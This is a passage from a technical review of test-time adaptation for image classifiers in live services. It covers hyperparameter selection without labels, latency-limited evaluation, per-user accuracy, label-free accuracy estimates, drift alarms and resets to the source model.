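An operator has no labels for the users' images, so the settings have to come from some substitute measure. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested how much accuracy this costs. They ran most methods with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and EATA with eight more that varied its own settings. Each measure then picked the combination it rated best. The table shows the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the source model scored 18.0%:

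| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% |
| Most consistent predictions on altered copies | 29.8% | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy on source images | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy on all test images | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% |

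Entropy is a poor measure for choosing settings for Tent and EATA because a collapsed model has the lowest entropy of all. EATA beat Tent by almost 5 points with settings chosen on the full test labels, but was more than 16 points behind Tent, and worse than no adaptation, with settings chosen on CIFAR-100-C. A comparison that uses test labels for tuning therefore favours methods with many settings. MEMO's accuracy hardly depended on the measure used to choose settings, since it resets after every image and the harm from a poor setting can't build up.

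Choosing settings with 100 labelled images drawn at random from the test data usually brought accuracy to within a point of the best settings, although EATA fell 3.7 points short. Labelling 100 photos takes little work, and a provider should probably do it. But in a service with 1,000 users, the sample would include no photos from at least 900 of them.

Settings that work on a short stream can fail on a longer one. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C, settings tuned on another dataset gave accuracy only 0.6 points below the best settings in a single pass. When Cygert and colleagues ran through the images ten times, settings chosen the same way gave 28.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best settings. An operator who tunes on a day's recorded traffic could easily choose settings that fail over a longer deployment.

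Even after tuning, adaptation sometimes did worse than leaving the model unchanged. On DomainNet-126, six of the seven methods scored below the source model's 54.7%, even with settings chosen using all the test labels. Cygert and colleagues used batches of only ten images, which may have hurt the methods that recompute normalization statistics.

### A stream that does not wait

In 2023, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* proposed a test in which images arrive as fast as the source model can classify them. A method that takes three times as long can adapt only to every third batch. If a method keeps its updates, its latest adapted model classifies the batches in between without learning from them. For MEMO and DDA, which don't keep updates, the source model classifies those batches.

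The study also tried a stricter version with only one model, in which every batch that arrives while the model is busy gets random answers. These are the errors on ImageNet-C, with a reset before each corruption:

| Method | Stream waits | Stream doesn't wait | One model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Source and batch statistics blended | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
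| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% | 89.7% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% | 87.0% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% | 92.6% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% | 85.3% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% | – |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% | – |

MEMO and DDA were so slow that the unadapted source model classified nearly all the images. SAR fell from second place to fourth, while EATA stayed first because it decides which images to skip before computing any gradients.

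SHOT did slightly better with fewer updates. When the model kept its updates from one corruption to the next, Tent and other methods without a filter also did better when they skipped batches. Fewer updates meant less drift, so being slow happened to help in this setting.

The version with one model is too harsh for most cloud services, which would queue a request or add a machine rather than return a random answer. The more lenient version assumes that a second model is always available. For a provider, the two differ mainly in cost.

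### Rankings under a time limit

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured time in milliseconds instead of relative to the model's own speed. Its main test applied nine methods to ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 on one graphics card with batches of 64. Combining 16 time limits with the 15 corruptions gave 240 comparisons.

Some limits are hard deadlines. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any it can't process in time. The score is the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on them, so a method that processes 41% of the batches can't score above 41%.

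Other limits represent a user's patience $T$. A late answer still counts, but Sreeram and colleagues multiply its value by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the time the frozen model needs (39.9 milliseconds here) and $d$ is the extra delay. Tent adds about 57 milliseconds. With a patience of 50 milliseconds, its answers keep 15% of their value. With 100 milliseconds they keep about half, and with a full second 94%.

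The table shows the strictest limit of each kind:

| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy, no limit | Batches served | Score, hard deadline | Score, 50 ms patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 39 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41 ms | 31.7% | 97% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| Tent | 97 ms | 42.9% | 41% | 16.6% | 6.5% |
| ETA | 98 ms | 48.4% | 41% | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 49.1% | 25% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
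| SAR | 195 ms | 44.1% | 21% | 7.8% | 2.7% |

CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited, but it came first in 29 of the 240 timed comparisons. ETA came first in 103 of them, though it never did without a time limit. Under the tightest deadline, the ranking was almost unrelated to the untimed one, with an average rank correlation of −0.19. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the two rankings nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.97.

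AdaBN is the best method in the table under both limits. It only normalizes with batch statistics, which did worse than no adaptation on the mixed batches tested by Jiang and colleagues. In *Tempora*, by contrast, every batch contains only one corruption, and the methods reset between corruptions. A provider that relied on these rankings alone could choose a method that is fast enough for a shared server but performs poorly on its data.

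For a cloud service, the slowdown mostly adds expense. On this hardware, the frozen model can process about 1,600 images per second and Tent about 660, so a busy service could avoid losing batches by running Tent on 2.4 times as many cards. But if each card adapted its own copy of the model, the same photo could get different predictions depending on which card received it.

The remaining limits cap the total time a method may spend adapting to a corruption, after which the model has to freeze. With a one-second limit, Tent adapted for about 18 batches and then scored 0.1% on the rest. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the network's running normalization statistics, which were still unreliable when the updates stopped. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT that keeps the source statistics, scored 32.2% after freezing. Stopping the updates is therefore not a safe emergency measure by itself.

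### Averages and individual users

Suppose that 100 users send the same number of photos. Adaptation raises accuracy by two points for 90 of them and lowers it by 15 points for the other ten. The average change is

$$\frac{90 \times 2 - 10 \times 15}{100} = +0.3 \text{ points}.$$

Judged by the average alone, this would look like a small success. If the ten also sent only a fifth as many photos as the others, the average over all photos would rise by 1.6 points, although those ten people would be just as badly off. Users with unusual cameras or subjects are the most likely to be in this group, and they may well be occasional users too.

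A test should therefore report accuracy for each user, next to the accuracy of the frozen source model on the same photos, because a method can be more accurate than Tent and still less accurate than the frozen model. For methods that choose their own normalization statistics, the frozen model should be run exactly as the service would run it without adaptation.

The test should also report accuracy just after a jump. In the earlier break-even example, the adapted model averages 64.9% over a visit of 100 batches, compared with 60% for the source model, but a user who leaves after ten batches gets only 55%. If requests from different users are interleaved, nearly every image follows a jump, so the test has to use an interleaved stream.

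The worst user's accuracy is necessary to report, but it is noisy. If a model is right 80% of the time for each of 1,000 users, and each user has 20 photos, two or three users would still be expected to score 50% or less by chance. The average accuracy over the worst-served tenth of users is steadier, provided evaluators identify those users on one set of photos and measure their accuracy on another.

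Labels for such a test are expensive, but a provider can reduce the number needed by labelling only photos on which the adapted and frozen models disagree. The models' accuracy can differ only on those photos. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 photos, and the provider labels 100 of those. If the adapted model is right on 45, the frozen model on 35 and neither on 20, the adapted model's estimated gain is 10 percentage points on the disagreements. Because these make up 10% of the photos, the overall gain is 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.9. Labelling 100 photos from the whole collection would give a standard error of about 2.8. The same method works for a group of users, though a single user rarely has enough disagreements.

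### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels may never arrive after deployment. The simplest estimate of accuracy is then the model's average confidence, but a collapsing model is very confident, so the estimate is too high when the model is failing.

AETTA, from Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, uses disagreement instead. It classifies each batch once normally and ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Let $D$ be the share of predictions that change. If the dropout versions behaved like independently trained models, and if their votes matched the true class probabilities, $D$ would equal the error rate on average. Collapse breaks the second assumption, because a collapsed model gives the same wrong answer every time. AETTA therefore increases the estimate when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

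$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{E_{\text{avg}}}{E_{\text{max}}}\right)^{-3} D.$$

Here $E_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the batch's average prediction and $E_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible entropy.

The next table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy of each batch, in percentage points, when six adaptation methods ran through 15 corruptions without planned resets:

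| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

AETTA was clearly the best of these, but its error of 6 to 9 points is larger than most of the gains from adaptation. An operator can use it to detect a collapse, but not to determine whether adaptation is helping by two points or hurting by two.

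The correction for concentrated predictions also assumes that a healthy batch contains many classes. Suppose a ten-class model correctly and confidently classifies a batch from a user who photographs only cats and dogs, in equal numbers. The entropy ratio is 0.30, so the correction multiplies the error estimate by about 37. If dropout changes 2% of the predictions, AETTA estimates an error of 73%. Mixing many users in each batch would reduce this problem, but would give one estimate for all of them.

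### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

An estimate doesn't specify when to intervene. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for the moment when the average error since deployment exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) > R_0(p_0) + \epsilon.$$

$R_k(p_k)$ is the expected error of the current model $p_k$ on batch $k$, and $\epsilon$ was 5 percentage points in most of their tests. The system can't observe these errors, so it counts uncertain predictions. A prediction is uncertain if $u$, which is 1 minus the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Under an assumption explained below, the average error is at least

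$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P(u_k > \lambda_k) \;-\; P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0 \text{ and correct}).$$

Suppose 45% of the predictions on users' photos are uncertain, and on labelled source images 10% were uncertain but correct. Then at least 35% of the users' predictions are wrong. If the source error was 20%, the average error has passed the limit of 25%. Schirmer and colleagues also add a margin for sampling error to the alarm, so that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, however long the system runs.

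The bound requires that the share of uncertain but correct predictions on users' photos exceed the share on source images by at most the share of confident mistakes. The bound therefore stays valid when the model makes confident mistakes, but it becomes too low, so the alarm sounds late or not at all. Because Tent makes a model more confident over time, the system adjusts the threshold as the model changes by running 1,000 labelled source images through the adapted model. Doing this after every batch of 64 users' photos would mean classifying about 16 times as many source images as users' photos.

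In experiments with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, the alarm went off within 25 steps on images with severe Gaussian noise. It did not go off on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused with a very high learning rate. For methods that adapt only the final layer, it failed under severe shifts until the researchers replaced uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype. The required assumption held in nearly all their tests, but an operator can't check it in a live service because doing so takes labelled test data.

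The average error since deployment responds slowly when errors rise late. If the error is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 100%, the average takes another 67 batches to pass 25%, or 667 if the jump comes after 10,000 batches. Adding a margin for sampling error delays detection further. The average also covers all users together, so it wouldn't detect the ten who lost 15 points each. A separate alarm for each account would detect them, but most accounts have too few photos to trigger it in time, and 1,000 alarms with a 20% false-alarm limit could produce up to 200 false alarms.

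The guarantee allows the distribution to change at any time, even abruptly, but it assumes that the images are independent of one another. A burst of nearly identical photos from one customer violates this assumption. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows how much a broken assumption can matter, using time-series forecasts whose true values become known later. Its test gives few false alarms if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. But each forecast covers 96 time steps and shares 95 of them with the next, so neighbouring scores are strongly related, and the test raised alarms even when the model was frozen. This kind of test is also poorly suited to data that arrive in runs from one user at a time, because the scores are not exchangeable even if every prediction is correct.

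### Falling back to the source model

An alarm is useful only if the response to it does less harm than the problem. Lee and colleagues restored the source model when AETTA's last five estimates were lower than the five before, or when an estimate fell below a fixed limit such as 20%. They compared this with resetting after every batch and with an oracle that reset exactly when the corruption changed. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

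| Adaptation method | Reset after every batch | Reset at true changes | Reset by AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | +33.6 | +38.9 | +36.8 |
| EATA | +51.3 | +22.2 | +48.6 |
| SAR | −7.0 | −3.3 | −5.7 |
| CoTTA | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| RoTTA | −22.6 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| SoTTA | −26.4 | +0.7 | −5.0 |
| Average | +5.1 | +8.7 | +11.7 |

AETTA has the highest average, but only because its resets restored Tent and EATA after they collapsed. For three of the four other methods, the resets discarded useful adaptation. AETTA beat the oracle on average because EATA failed in the middle of a corruption, and the oracle's reset at the next change came too late. An operator whose method rarely collapses might do better with a less sensitive trigger.

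Resetting to the source model is also not always safe. In *Tempora*, the frozen ResNet-50 correctly classified only 2.6% of ImageNet-C images with severe impulse noise. If a service keeps separate parameters for each account, it can reset one account and leave the others adapted. If accounts share weights, a reset that helps users who were losing accuracy also removes the benefit of adaptation for everyone else.

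### Fixed parameters and live services

Many companies use a model through someone else's interface, so they can't change its weights, including those in the normalization layers. Maharana and colleagues list adapting such black-box systems as a direction for future research. A customer can still alter the input or process the output. For example, the customer can vote over cropped copies of an input, as ZERO does, if the interface returns the probabilities needed to select the confident copies. But 64 copies may cost 64 times as much as one request. Correcting for a user's class frequencies also needs probabilities, but takes only one request.

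Certified devices are hard to adapt because the approval covers a particular version of the model. However, the US Food and Drug Administration allows manufacturers of medical devices to submit a plan of future changes to their AI software, with the tests that each change must pass. Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Testing each change before use is hard when the weights change after every batch. A fixed rule that adjusts each input separately is easier to certify, because the manufacturer can test the rule once and anyone can later reproduce a given result. If the model used batch statistics, even with frozen weights, one patient's result would depend on which other patients were in the batch and couldn't be reproduced from that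 patient's data alone.

The experiments in this section all replay existing datasets, and Niu and colleagues describe freezing a model after deployment as the traditional practice. A provider can test adaptation on its own traffic by running an adapted copy in the background while users continue to receive the frozen model's answers. The copy receives requests in their real order and from the real mix of users, and its predictions don't reach users if it collapses.
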